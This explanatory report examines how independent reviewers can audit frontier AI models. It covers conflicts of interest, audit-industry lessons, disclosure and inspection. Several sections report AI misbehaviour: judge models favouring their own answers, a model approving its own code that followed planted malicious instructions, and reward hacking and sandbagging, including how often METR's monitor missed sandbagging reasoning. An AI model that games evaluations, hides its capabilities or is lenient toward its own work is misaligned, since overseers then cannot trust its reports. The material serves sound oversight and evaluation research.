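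Newer models show a similar pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. They tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers did not remove the bias, which was slightly larger than when the names were shown.

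Claude Opus 5's measured bias towards its own answers was 0.97 places, below the average. It ranked its answers above 99.4 per cent of the competition, but the eight judges together also ranked them best by a wide margin.

Comparing judges on the same answer removes differences in quality between answers, but it can't show which judge is right. If GPT-5.6 Sol has correct information about a drug that the other models lack, it will include that information in its answer and then rightly rank that answer higher. Doctors had not finished checking the answers when Ansari and colleagues published, so some of the gap between judges could come from better information.

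*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) avoided this difficulty by using tasks with a known correct answer, which separate justified preference from the harmful kind, where a model prefers its own wrong answer. Larger models showed less harmful preference, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it. It persisted, however, particularly on questions the judging model had itself got wrong, where a reviewer most needs a second opinion.

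Other studies found little favouritism, or the opposite. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own work, nine marked it down and three did neither. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, found no strong tendency for frontier judges to favour models from their own families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference after using human scores to control for quality. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), one small Gemma model overrated itself by almost 11 points on a health benchmark, while the Llama models showed no strong preference.

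A reviewer therefore can't assume the size or even the direction of the bias without testing the particular model on the particular task. The wording of the task probably matters too, because the rubric study found comparatively little bias on criteria that are easier to verify. "Did the model delete the log file?" should be a safer question than "Was the model honest?"

Anthropic's Petri trial comes closest to a real safety review. As a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models were closer to theirs. Anthropic describes its evidence of family bias as slight. Because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had tuned the judge's instructions for Claude, somebody else should repeat the test.

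Differences in strictness between reviewing models can matter more than a model's bias toward its own family. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the same 3,534 medical responses as safe or unsafe, and agreed on 67 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano labelled 1,147 responses unsafe that Sonnet 5 labelled safe, while the reverse happened only 15 times. A developer that could choose the reviewing model might greatly improve its results without making its own model safer.

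In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. The models tended to be more lenient if they had taken the action earlier in the same conversation than if they saw it in a new one. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model cheated should therefore paste the transcript into a new conversation instead of asking at the end of the task.

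### When two models miss the same flaw

A reviewing model can be fair and still miss the same problems as the model it audits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one large set of four-option questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent.

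On those questions, having the same maker raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, raising agreement by about 5 points for each standard deviation a model scored above the average. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge scored weaker models too high because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. The inflation was often worse for models from the judge's own maker.

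In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Nine AI judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a much larger Llama model as 67 per cent, though on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

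Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Reviewers want the most capable model they can get, but as models improve, the one they choose is more likely to share the mistakes of the system under review.

Recent frontier models also tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on picking the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they shared errors 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Three Gemini models, all from Google, had an error correlation of 0.42, so separate ownership did not make errors more independent. The average error correlation between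 frontier models and small open-weight models was only 0.07.

The correlation largely determines what a second reviewing model is worth. If two models each miss a flaw with probability *m*, and their misses have correlation *r*, both miss it with probability

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the chance that both miss the flaw if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap. Suppose each model misses 20 per cent of flaws:

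| Correlation of misses | Both models miss | Share of the first model's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 80% |
| 0.07 (frontier and open-weight) | 5% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.56 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) | 13% | 35% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses three times as many flaws as two independent models would. The measured correlations come from models choosing between responses, so they are only a rough guide to how often models miss the same safety problem.

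A weaker second model can be the better choice. When the two miss rates differ, *m*² becomes *m*₁*m*₂, and *m*(1 − *m*) becomes the square root of *m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂). If a frontier model misses 20 per cent of flaws, an open-weight model misses 40 per cent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.07, about 9 per cent of flaws get past both, compared with 13 per cent for two frontier models. The open-weight model would have to miss about 58 per cent of flaws before the frontier pair did as well.

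Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven.

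### What auditors must test before relying on it

Financial auditors routinely use evidence that the client produced, such as a list of unpaid invoices printed from the company's own system. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence requires them to test whether such information is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to ensure that it is. They must also decide whether it is precise and detailed enough for their purpose.

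Separate requirements cover specialists, such as an actuary who estimates a pension liability. The auditor has to assess the specialist's skill and relationship with the company, and then evaluate the data, methods and assumptions behind the figure. The more influence the company has over the specialist's judgement, the more evidence the auditor needs.

Like the actuary, a reviewing model from the audited developer applies a skill that the reviewer needs to assess, and the developer has complete influence over how the model was trained. The model's list of flagged transcripts resembles the list of invoices. METR tested the accuracy of the transcript list by checking all 27 flagged attempts, and it rejected 13.

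Completeness is harder to test, because the reviewer has to look for cases that aren't on the list. METR ran its monitor on known examples. The monitor caught 95 per cent of reward hacks by other models, but only 79 per cent of artificial examples of reasoning about sandbagging.

The lower figure concerns sandbagging, which is more dangerous to miss because it makes the model look less capable than it is. A missed reward hack counts as a success, so the model looks more capable than it is and an assessment of dangerous abilities errs on the side of caution. METR acknowledges that its evidence against sandbagging was weak, and it put more weight on the model's results fitting the expected trend.

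### Planted flaws and human checks

METR's use of known examples is the most valuable safeguard because it directly measures the reviewing model's miss rate, whoever made the model. Reviewers can mix planted flaws into the real transcripts and count how many the model finds. If they plant 60 flaws and the model finds them all, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the model misses fewer than 5 per cent of flaws of that kind.

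The result of a test with planted flaws may not carry over to other kinds of flaws. People can only plant flaws they have thought of, and artificial examples may be easier to spot than real ones. The examples also need to be new to the developer, unlike METR's artificial sandbagging examples, which came from its published MALT dataset. The reviewer should repeat the test whenever the reviewing model changes.

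People should also read a random sample of the work the model passed. METR's monitor left 358 attempts unflagged. If it had caught only half of the real cheating, 14 cases would have remained, and a person who read 36 of the unflagged attempts at random would have had a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had missed only four cases, that chance would fall to 35 per cent. The person would then have to read about half of the 358 to be 95 per cent sure of finding one. Random checks are therefore a good way to expose a bad reviewing model but a poor way to find rare flaws.

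Human readers make mistakes too. Awuni and colleagues asked researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers. They kept the work of two researchers, who agreed on only two thirds of the pairs. For ambiguous cases, a second human reader may be as useful as a second model.

### Other makers, fixed versions and weaker models

Using models from several developers protects a reviewer against favouritism and against one company changing its model. It protects much less against shared mistakes, as the correlation of 0.56 suggests. A developer may also refuse to let a reviewer send an unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor's servers.

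The reviewer can run open-weight models on its own machines, which avoids the confidentiality problem. These models also stay the same until the reviewer replaces them, so a miss rate measured in March still applies to similar transcripts in June.

The main drawback of small open-weight judges is that they are less accurate. Hossain and colleagues compared five of them with three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The open-weight judges were right 66 per cent of the time on average, against 92 per cent for the frontier models. On a second set of comparisons, about the safety of responses, the averages were closer, at 65 and 71 per cent. The open-weight models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and larger ones would presumably do better. Their errors might then also become more like those of frontier models, so a reviewer would have to measure the correlation again.

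The way a reviewer combines the models' judgements also affects the result. In a majority vote, several weak models can outvote the one that detected the problem. On the first set of comparisons, a mixed panel of six frontier and five open-weight models was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On the safety comparisons, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3 per cent. When a missed flaw is much worse than a false alarm, it makes more sense for people to check anything that any model flags than to rely on a majority vote.

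That rule takes staff time. Imagine 10,000 transcripts, of which 50 contain a serious flaw. The developer's own frontier model misses 20 per cent of the flaws and wrongly flags 3.5 per cent of the clean transcripts, about the rate in METR's assessment. An open-weight model misses 40 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent. If a person needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, the options compare as follows:

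| Reviewing model | Flaws missed | Hours spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's frontier model alone | 10 | 58 |
| Open-weight model alone | 20 | 166 |
| Both, checking anything either flags (correlation 0.07) | About 5 | Up to 224 |

Replacing the developer's model with the weaker one makes the review more independent but doubles the number of missed flaws, which is a serious drawback. Using both models halves the number of missed flaws but requires up to four times as much checking. A small reviewer could use both models only for questions where a missed flaw would change the conclusion, such as whether the model under review was sandbagging, and use the developer's model alone for the rest.

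## Conflicts that a concentrated industry cannot avoid

Few accounting firms can audit a large company, and each independence rule may exclude one of them, so large companies face a trade-off between independence and competence when they choose an auditor. A reviewer choosing a model faces much the same trade-off. In AI, there are few leading developers, few suppliers to them and few specialist reviewers, and many of these have ties to one another.

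### Four audit firms

Andersen's fall left four large firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. In a 2003 study of mergers in the profession, GAO found that they audited 78 per cent of American public companies, or 99 per cent measured by the companies' sales. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) found that they audited 98 per cent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. They still audit about 90 per cent of "large accelerated filers", roughly the companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares, according to Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026). Smaller companies have many more options. Accounting Today's *Big Four hold onto their share of SEC market* (2026) counts 219 firms outside the ten biggest, which together audit 35 per cent of the companies registered with the SEC.

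For its 2008 report, GAO surveyed a random sample of almost 600 companies. About 80 per cent of the large ones said they had three or fewer alternatives to their present auditor, and 57 per cent called this inadequate. Most would not consider a firm outside the Big Four, usually because they doubted it could handle their size and complexity. The lack of choice did not seem to raise their audit fees much. Large companies in industries where the audit market was 10 per cent more concentrated than average paid only about half a per cent more.

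Independence rules narrow the choice further. Ninety-six per cent of the large companies bought some non-audit service from a Big Four firm, and a firm that supplies a banned service can't also be the auditor. In its 2003 study, GAO imagined a multinational oil company that uses one of the four as its auditor and another for internal audit work. If the board decides to change auditors, two firms remain, but one of them serves only small oil companies. The company has one realistic candidate, and that firm probably knows it has no competitor. The example is plausible because by 2002 two firms audited about 95 per cent of the assets in petroleum and coal products, up from 62 per cent for the top two five years earlier.

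Companies cause part of this shortage by how they buy services. Some told GAO they kept at least one Big Four firm free of prohibited work so that they could hire it as auditor if they had to. Only 9 per cent of the large companies that had kept their auditor said independence restrictions mattered greatly in that decision.

Concentration also makes it harder to punish an audit firm. In August 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters that created more than $11 billion of phony losses for wealthy clients. Prosecutors charged the firm with conspiracy but did not seek an indictment, and agreed to defer the case if KPMG paid $456 million, cooperated and set up an ethics programme. In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales*, Gonzales (2005) said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and "even have an impact on the national economy".

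Justice Department officials later declined to tell GAO whether they had considered what losing another big audit firm would do. GAO estimated the effect with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares, so that four equal firms would score 2,500. The authorities then called any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. The American audit market scored 2,300, and losing the smallest of the four firms would have raised that to about 3,000. A firm that expects prosecutors to spare it expects to lose less if a cover-up comes to light, which in DeAngelo's terms is a smaller *L*. A government that relied on a single organisation to test models for deception would likewise find it hard to disqualify that organisation.

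### Who owns and supplies whom in AI

Only a few companies build models near the frontier, and METR's pilot covered four of them. These companies depend on an equally small group of cloud and chip companies. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 made its ties to them unusually visible. The figures below come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), except the Microsoft commitment, which comes from *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

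| Company | Stake in Anthropic at listing | Anthropic's minimum spending with it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | 13.4% | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Not published | $44.9 billion |

All three also resell Claude and compete with it. Sales through their marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought shares at the listing, as did Microsoft, long a major investor in OpenAI.

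The SEC's rule on business relationships covers an auditor's dealings with shareholders who have significant influence over a client. Accountants normally presume such influence only when a shareholder has at least 20 per cent of the votes, and Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry none. But accountants also consider large transactions and technological dependence between shareholder and client, and Anthropic has both with Amazon and Google. A reviewer that sold a joint product with Amazon could therefore break the rule by reviewing Anthropic.

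A reviewer can acquire an indirect tie without noticing. If Google gives it free cloud computing, the gift comes from a competitor of OpenAI and a shareholder in Anthropic, whose stake was worth about $147 billion at the listing price. Epoch AI's portfolio of unnamed semiconductor stocks could easily include one of Anthropic's new shareholders. Menlo Ventures, which has a partner on Goodfire's board, holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $14 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). That is over ten times Goodfire's valuation in February. The same article lists Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropic money reaches METR and Epoch AI, as current investors in Anthropic.

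Many indirect ties are too weak to matter. Assuming, for illustration, that Amazon is worth $2.5 trillion, its Anthropic stake is about 6 per cent of its value. A reviewer with $100,000 of Amazon shares would then lose about $60 if Anthropic's value fell by 1 per cent. A rule against every such holding would cover ordinary pension funds and achieve little. A large gift of computing from Amazon to the reviewer would be a much stronger tie.

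Customers this scarce also have unusual bargaining power. Anthropic told some of the 22 banks handling its listing to put no more than four bankers on the deal, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). The banks complained in private, found a way around the limit and shared more than half a billion dollars in fees. A non-profit with a few dozen researchers will struggle to negotiate better terms than Wall Street's biggest banks accepted.

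### Sorting the conflicts

No rule could remove all these ties without ending most reviews, so somebody has to decide which to ban and which to tolerate. Three questions can guide the decision:

- Can the reviewer or the developer cut the tie and still hold the review?
- What competence or access would the review lose?
- Can someone without the tie re-check the result?

A rule should prohibit a tie between a reviewer and an AI developer if they can cut it and the review would lose little. A cap is better when the review would lose a lot if they cut the tie completely, and a small tie does much less harm than a large one. If they can't cut the tie, or cutting it would exclude the only people who understand the system, the reviewer should disclose it and someone without the tie should repeat the work it could have affected. If no such person exists, the reviewer can still publish its findings,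 but nobody should present them as independent.

The developer and the reviewer both have an interest in claiming that nobody else is qualified to do the review. Whoever makes that claim should have to name the alternatives they considered and explain why each was unsuitable.

Six ties from the earlier discussion give these results:

| Tie | Can they cut it? | What the review would lose | Re-check by someone without the tie | Result |
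|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needing permission to examine an unreleased model | No | Everything | Partial, after release | Disclosure and second review |
| Free credits for unrelated work | Yes | Nothing directly, but poorer groups would do less research | Possible | Cap |
| A lead reviewer's shares in the developer | Yes, by selling or stepping aside | Little, if someone else can lead | Possible | Prohibition |
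| Past employment at the developer | Only by excluding the person | Knowledge of how the developer works | Usually possible | Prohibition on judging their own work, otherwise disclosure and second review |
| Advice on the control under review | Only by using another reviewer | Knowledge of the control | Possible if another specialist exists | Prohibition for that control |
| Developer's model as the only grader | Yes, by adding another grader | Little | Possible | Prohibition |

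Reviewers of an unreleased AI model cannot avoid some dependence on its developer. The model exists only on computers that the developer controls, so the developer's staff have to give reviewers access and explain how it works. Even bank examiners, who have a legal right of entry, rely on the bank's employees in this way. A legislature could, however, remove the developer's freedom to refuse access.

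Until that happens, a second reviewer would need the same permission and feel the same pressure. METR sent the companies in its pilot a courtesy draft a week before publication. It wasn't asking for their approval, but it still needs their goodwill for the next round. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". Once the model goes on sale, outsiders can re-check part of such a review by repeating the tests that need only ordinary access. They can't re-check the parts that cover hidden reasoning or models that a company uses only internally.

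Reviewers can refuse free credits for unrelated work, but banning them would hit poorer groups hardest, so a cap is fairer. The International Code's 15 per cent threshold for fees is a reasonable starting point. The cap should also count gifts from cloud companies with large stakes in the developer. Otherwise Google, which has a stake in Anthropic, could give a reviewer of Anthropic more than Anthropic itself is allowed to give.

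Letting a shareholder lead a review is also a choice. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, but this excuse is weaker for Anthropic shareholders now that the company has listed. OpenAI has put off its own listing to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Former OpenAI employees who can't sell their shares yet can let someone else lead the review.

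Reviewers' past employment at AI developers is an unavoidable conflict only while the market is small. Almost everyone who has trained a frontier model learned to do it at one of a few companies, and founding more reviewing organisations wouldn't change that. Reviewing organisations can reduce the conflict by hiring from several developers, so that a former Google researcher reviews OpenAI and a former OpenAI researcher reviews Google. But if the former Google researcher later reviews Anthropic and still has Google shares, they indirectly own a small part of the company under review, because Google owns part of Anthropic.

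A reviewer can avoid new conflicts by refusing to give developers private advice. But if it has already advised on a control, the conflict lasts for as long as the developer uses that control. Banning advisers from reviewing such controls may leave only one qualified reviewer, or none. If there is none, the adviser could do the review, disclose its role and have a less specialised team repeat the main tests. That exception should end as soon as another specialist is available.

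A reviewer does not have to rely on the developer's model alone for grading, since it can add an open-weight model. But frontier models share some mistakes, and a reviewer can't remove those by cutting its tie with one developer.

### Is scarcity a reason or an excuse?

Strict rules need not disqualify every capable reviewer, as critics say they would. Imagine 40 people outside the developers who can judge whether a certain model schemes. Thirty per cent own shares in its developer, 25 per cent worked there recently and 20 per cent advised on its safeguards. If these ties were independent, 42 per cent (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80), or about 17 people, would have none. The real number would probably be higher, because the former employees are often the shareholders. If every recent employee also owned shares, 56 per cent (0.70 × 0.80), or about 22 people, would have no ties.

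Seventeen people could staff several reviews. But a ban on reviewing one's own advice has to cover the whole organisation, which makes the critics' case much stronger. If the 40 people work at five organisations and three advised the developer, the ban excludes everyone at those three, including people who never saw the advice.

Accounting offers the critics more support. More than two decades after Andersen's fall, no fifth firm has joined the Big Four at the top of the market. Of the mid-sized and smaller audit firms that GAO surveyed, 74 per cent said they did not want more large clients. Some feared that one lawsuit over a large client could ruin them, and many had found easier work in consulting. In Britain, AB magazine's *Fingers in pies* reports that all 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another.

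Smaller firms may also do worse work. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* reports that in 2025 PCAOB inspectors found the Big Four had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 8 per cent of the audits inspected. The figure was 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton, the next two firms in the comparison. The inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these rates don't describe all of a firm's work. The Big Four's rate was 26 per cent two years earlier, so experience and size don't guarantee good audits.

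Supporters of strict rules reply that scarcity is the usual excuse for weak ones, and that demand creates qualified firms. They can point out that the Big Four's share of American companies with less than $100 million in revenue fell from 44 to 22 per cent between 2002 and 2006, as the large firms dropped small clients or raised their prices and other firms took over. The British audit regulator reports that firms outside the Big Four now do 40 per cent of the audits of "public interest entities" (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers), up from 22 per cent at the start of the decade (FRC, 2025). Demand was not the only cause, because the regulator had helped smaller firms to build up their quality systems. The Big Four still collect 91 per cent of the fees for these audits, which shows that much of the growth came from smaller clients.

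After the law stopped auditors from selling certain consulting services to their own clients, GAO found that many smaller accounting firms had moved into that work. This supports the view that firms respond to rules, but the consulting work also kept some of these smaller firms from competing for large audits.

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic added that pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, at least four times what Koivula and Tlaie suggested that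 a developer pay into a common fund. Anthropic can't make its rivals join such a fund, and paying a reviewer now may be better than waiting for one, but with that much money available, the lack of a fund is at least partly a choice.

Governments can also train reviewers themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared audits in nine settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance. Public bodies did more of the auditing where risks were severe and a few companies dominated the industry. Such industries need fewer separate audits, so it matters less that governments hire slowly. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, and estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. They did not measure whether public auditors do better work, and nine cases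 could not establish it. A public body would also have to recruit from the same small pool at first, but it could train people who have never worked for a developer.

If accounting is a guide, demand will probably create reviewers for ordinary AI products fairly quickly, and reviewers for unreleased frontier models much more slowly. An audit firm can learn on small clients before it takes larger ones. An AI reviewer can practise on open-weight models, but it can't learn to judge a frontier developer's training records and internal monitoring without seeing them. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise, and an accreditation scheme with separate endorsements for each specialty. A consortium would let newcomers learn beside an experienced reviewer. The endorsements would make it easier to test claims that reviewers are scarce, because anyone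 could count the organisations qualified for each task.

An exemption granted because nobody else is qualified should expire, perhaps after two years, and the developer should have to give a second team access in the meantime. Otherwise the current reviewers will remain the only ones with enough experience to qualify.

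## Disclosure, inspection and enforcement

Rules on shares, advice and rotation do little unless somebody checks that people obey them. Accounting firms long did most of this checking themselves. In 1999, under a settlement with the SEC, staff at PricewaterhouseCoopers had to report any investment or other tie that broke the independence rules. They reported 8,064 violations, and almost half the partners admitted at least one. An outside lawyer then tested a random sample of partners and found that more than three quarters had failed to report at least one violation.

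AI reviewers are at roughly the stage accountants had reached before 2002. They write their own conflict policies and report on their own compliance.

### How accounting enforces independence

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB can cancel the registration, which would end that part of the firm's business.

Before taking on a client, and at least once a year afterwards, a registered firm must describe in writing to the client's audit committee every relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence, discuss these relationships with the committee, and confirm that it is independent. Enron's Audit Committee also got a yearly assurance from Andersen, but a written list gives directors specific relationships to question. Investors get less detail. The company publishes what it paid its auditor in each of the last two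 years, divided into audit, audit-related, tax and other fees.

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. According to Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now*, inspectors examine the whole firm, including its leadership, its independence checks and how it pays its partners. They also review individual audits, 50 to 60 a year at each of the Big Four. The published report describes serious faults without naming the client. Criticism of the firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months, which encourages quick fixes but keeps investors from learning about the problems.

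The PCAOB can fine a firm, revoke its registration or bar individuals from auditing, and the SEC can bring its own cases. In 2019 PwC paid the SEC more than $7.9 million because it had helped design and install financial reporting software for a company it audited, and had not properly informed audit committees about 19 projects for 15 clients. In 2024 the PCAOB fined PwC $2.75 million over weaknesses in its system for monitoring independence. Because PwC has billions of dollars in revenue, the publicity probably hurt it more than either payment.

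The PCAOB's reports on large firms now also list independence violations, many of them found by the firms themselves. The counts are a poor way to rank firms, because a firm that checks its employees' brokerage accounts carefully will find more violations than one that doesn't.

### Do inspections improve audits?

Some of the best evidence on whether inspection improves audits comes from countries that kept inspectors out. Foreign companies that list shares in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but several governments, including China's, refused for years to let it inspect auditors on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. The auditors subject to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients'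 financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of managing earnings. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, so existing differences between countries are a less likely explanation.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares American companies whose auditors became subject to inspection at different times. A company's share price reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once the inspection regime covered its auditor, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. That trust could have been mistaken, but together with Lamoreaux's results this is fairly good evidence that inspections help.

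The PCAOB's own figures are weaker evidence, because inspectors may find fewer faults either when audits improve or when inspections become more lenient. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) summarises the Board's report that audit quality kept improving that year. The Board also got new members and a new chair in 2025, and took fewer enforcement actions than in 2024 (Mondaq, *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*). Nothing shows that its inspectors went easier on firms, but its statistics can't rule that out.

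### Disclosure without inspection

Disclosure is much cheaper than inspection, and most AI reviewers already disclose some of their ties. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how disclosure affects advice in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some students had to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. They were advised by others who could study the jar up close. The guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high. The experimenters disclosed the incentive for high guesses to some guessers and hid it from the rest.

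| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had raised the advice by $4, so the guesses still went up, and these guessers earned less than those who did not know about it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

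The advisers were students playing for small sums, with no reputation to protect. A reviewer who publishes under its own name has more to lose. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, ran a related experiment in which the people taking advice could punish the adviser at some cost to themselves, and found that disclosure then reduced the bias. So disclosure seems to work much better when the recipient can act on it.

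Audit committees can act on a disclosure by replacing the auditor or refusing to buy a service from it, and their chairs told the PCAOB that they use inspection reports to compare firms. Somebody who reads that METR gets free tokens from OpenAI can't replace METR, and has little idea how far to adjust its findings, or even in which direction, because a reviewer anxious to look independent might be too harsh.

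Disclosure is worth requiring because researchers and journalists can compare a reviewer's donor list with a developer's shareholder list, even though few ordinary readers will. Disclosure rules also help enforcement, because it is far easier for an inspector to prove that a reviewer omitted a donor than to prove that the donor influenced a finding.

### The reviewers' own standard

AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of reviewing organisations, is the closest thing AI reviewers have to a professional standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its minimum conditions, which start with access. A reviewer should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to examine its internals. It should also have enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation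 of results.

SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, describes how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and if its access was inadequate, it says so publicly. It accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, refuses it from others, and discloses which companies paid. The payment can never depend on the result. Developers see a report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

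These rules are sensible, and those on payment and redaction match or exceed what several developers have agreed to in contracts. But AEF-1 binds reviewers, not the developers who decide on access. SecureBio is currently reviewing a chapter of a risk report for Anthropic, and in that role it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio applies its principles to every "model assessment", which may not include the review of a chapter. A reviewer offered worse terms than AEF-1 requires can refuse the work or disclose the shortfall, and will usually be tempted to take the work and disclose.

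AEF-1 also judges one assessment at a time, whereas Adan and colleagues ask whether a reviewer could repeat its work next year without anyone's permission. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that reviewers who designed the tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. They treat a grant as under the reviewer's control while it lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that test, METR's $71 million in commitments gives it a good deal of independence, much more than its free tokens do.

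### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed a one-page accord on the safety of frontier models. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
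3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This is close to the structure Sarbanes-Oxley gave listed companies, but it is not backed by law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review explains that it creates no legal duty. It sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes it as voluntary.

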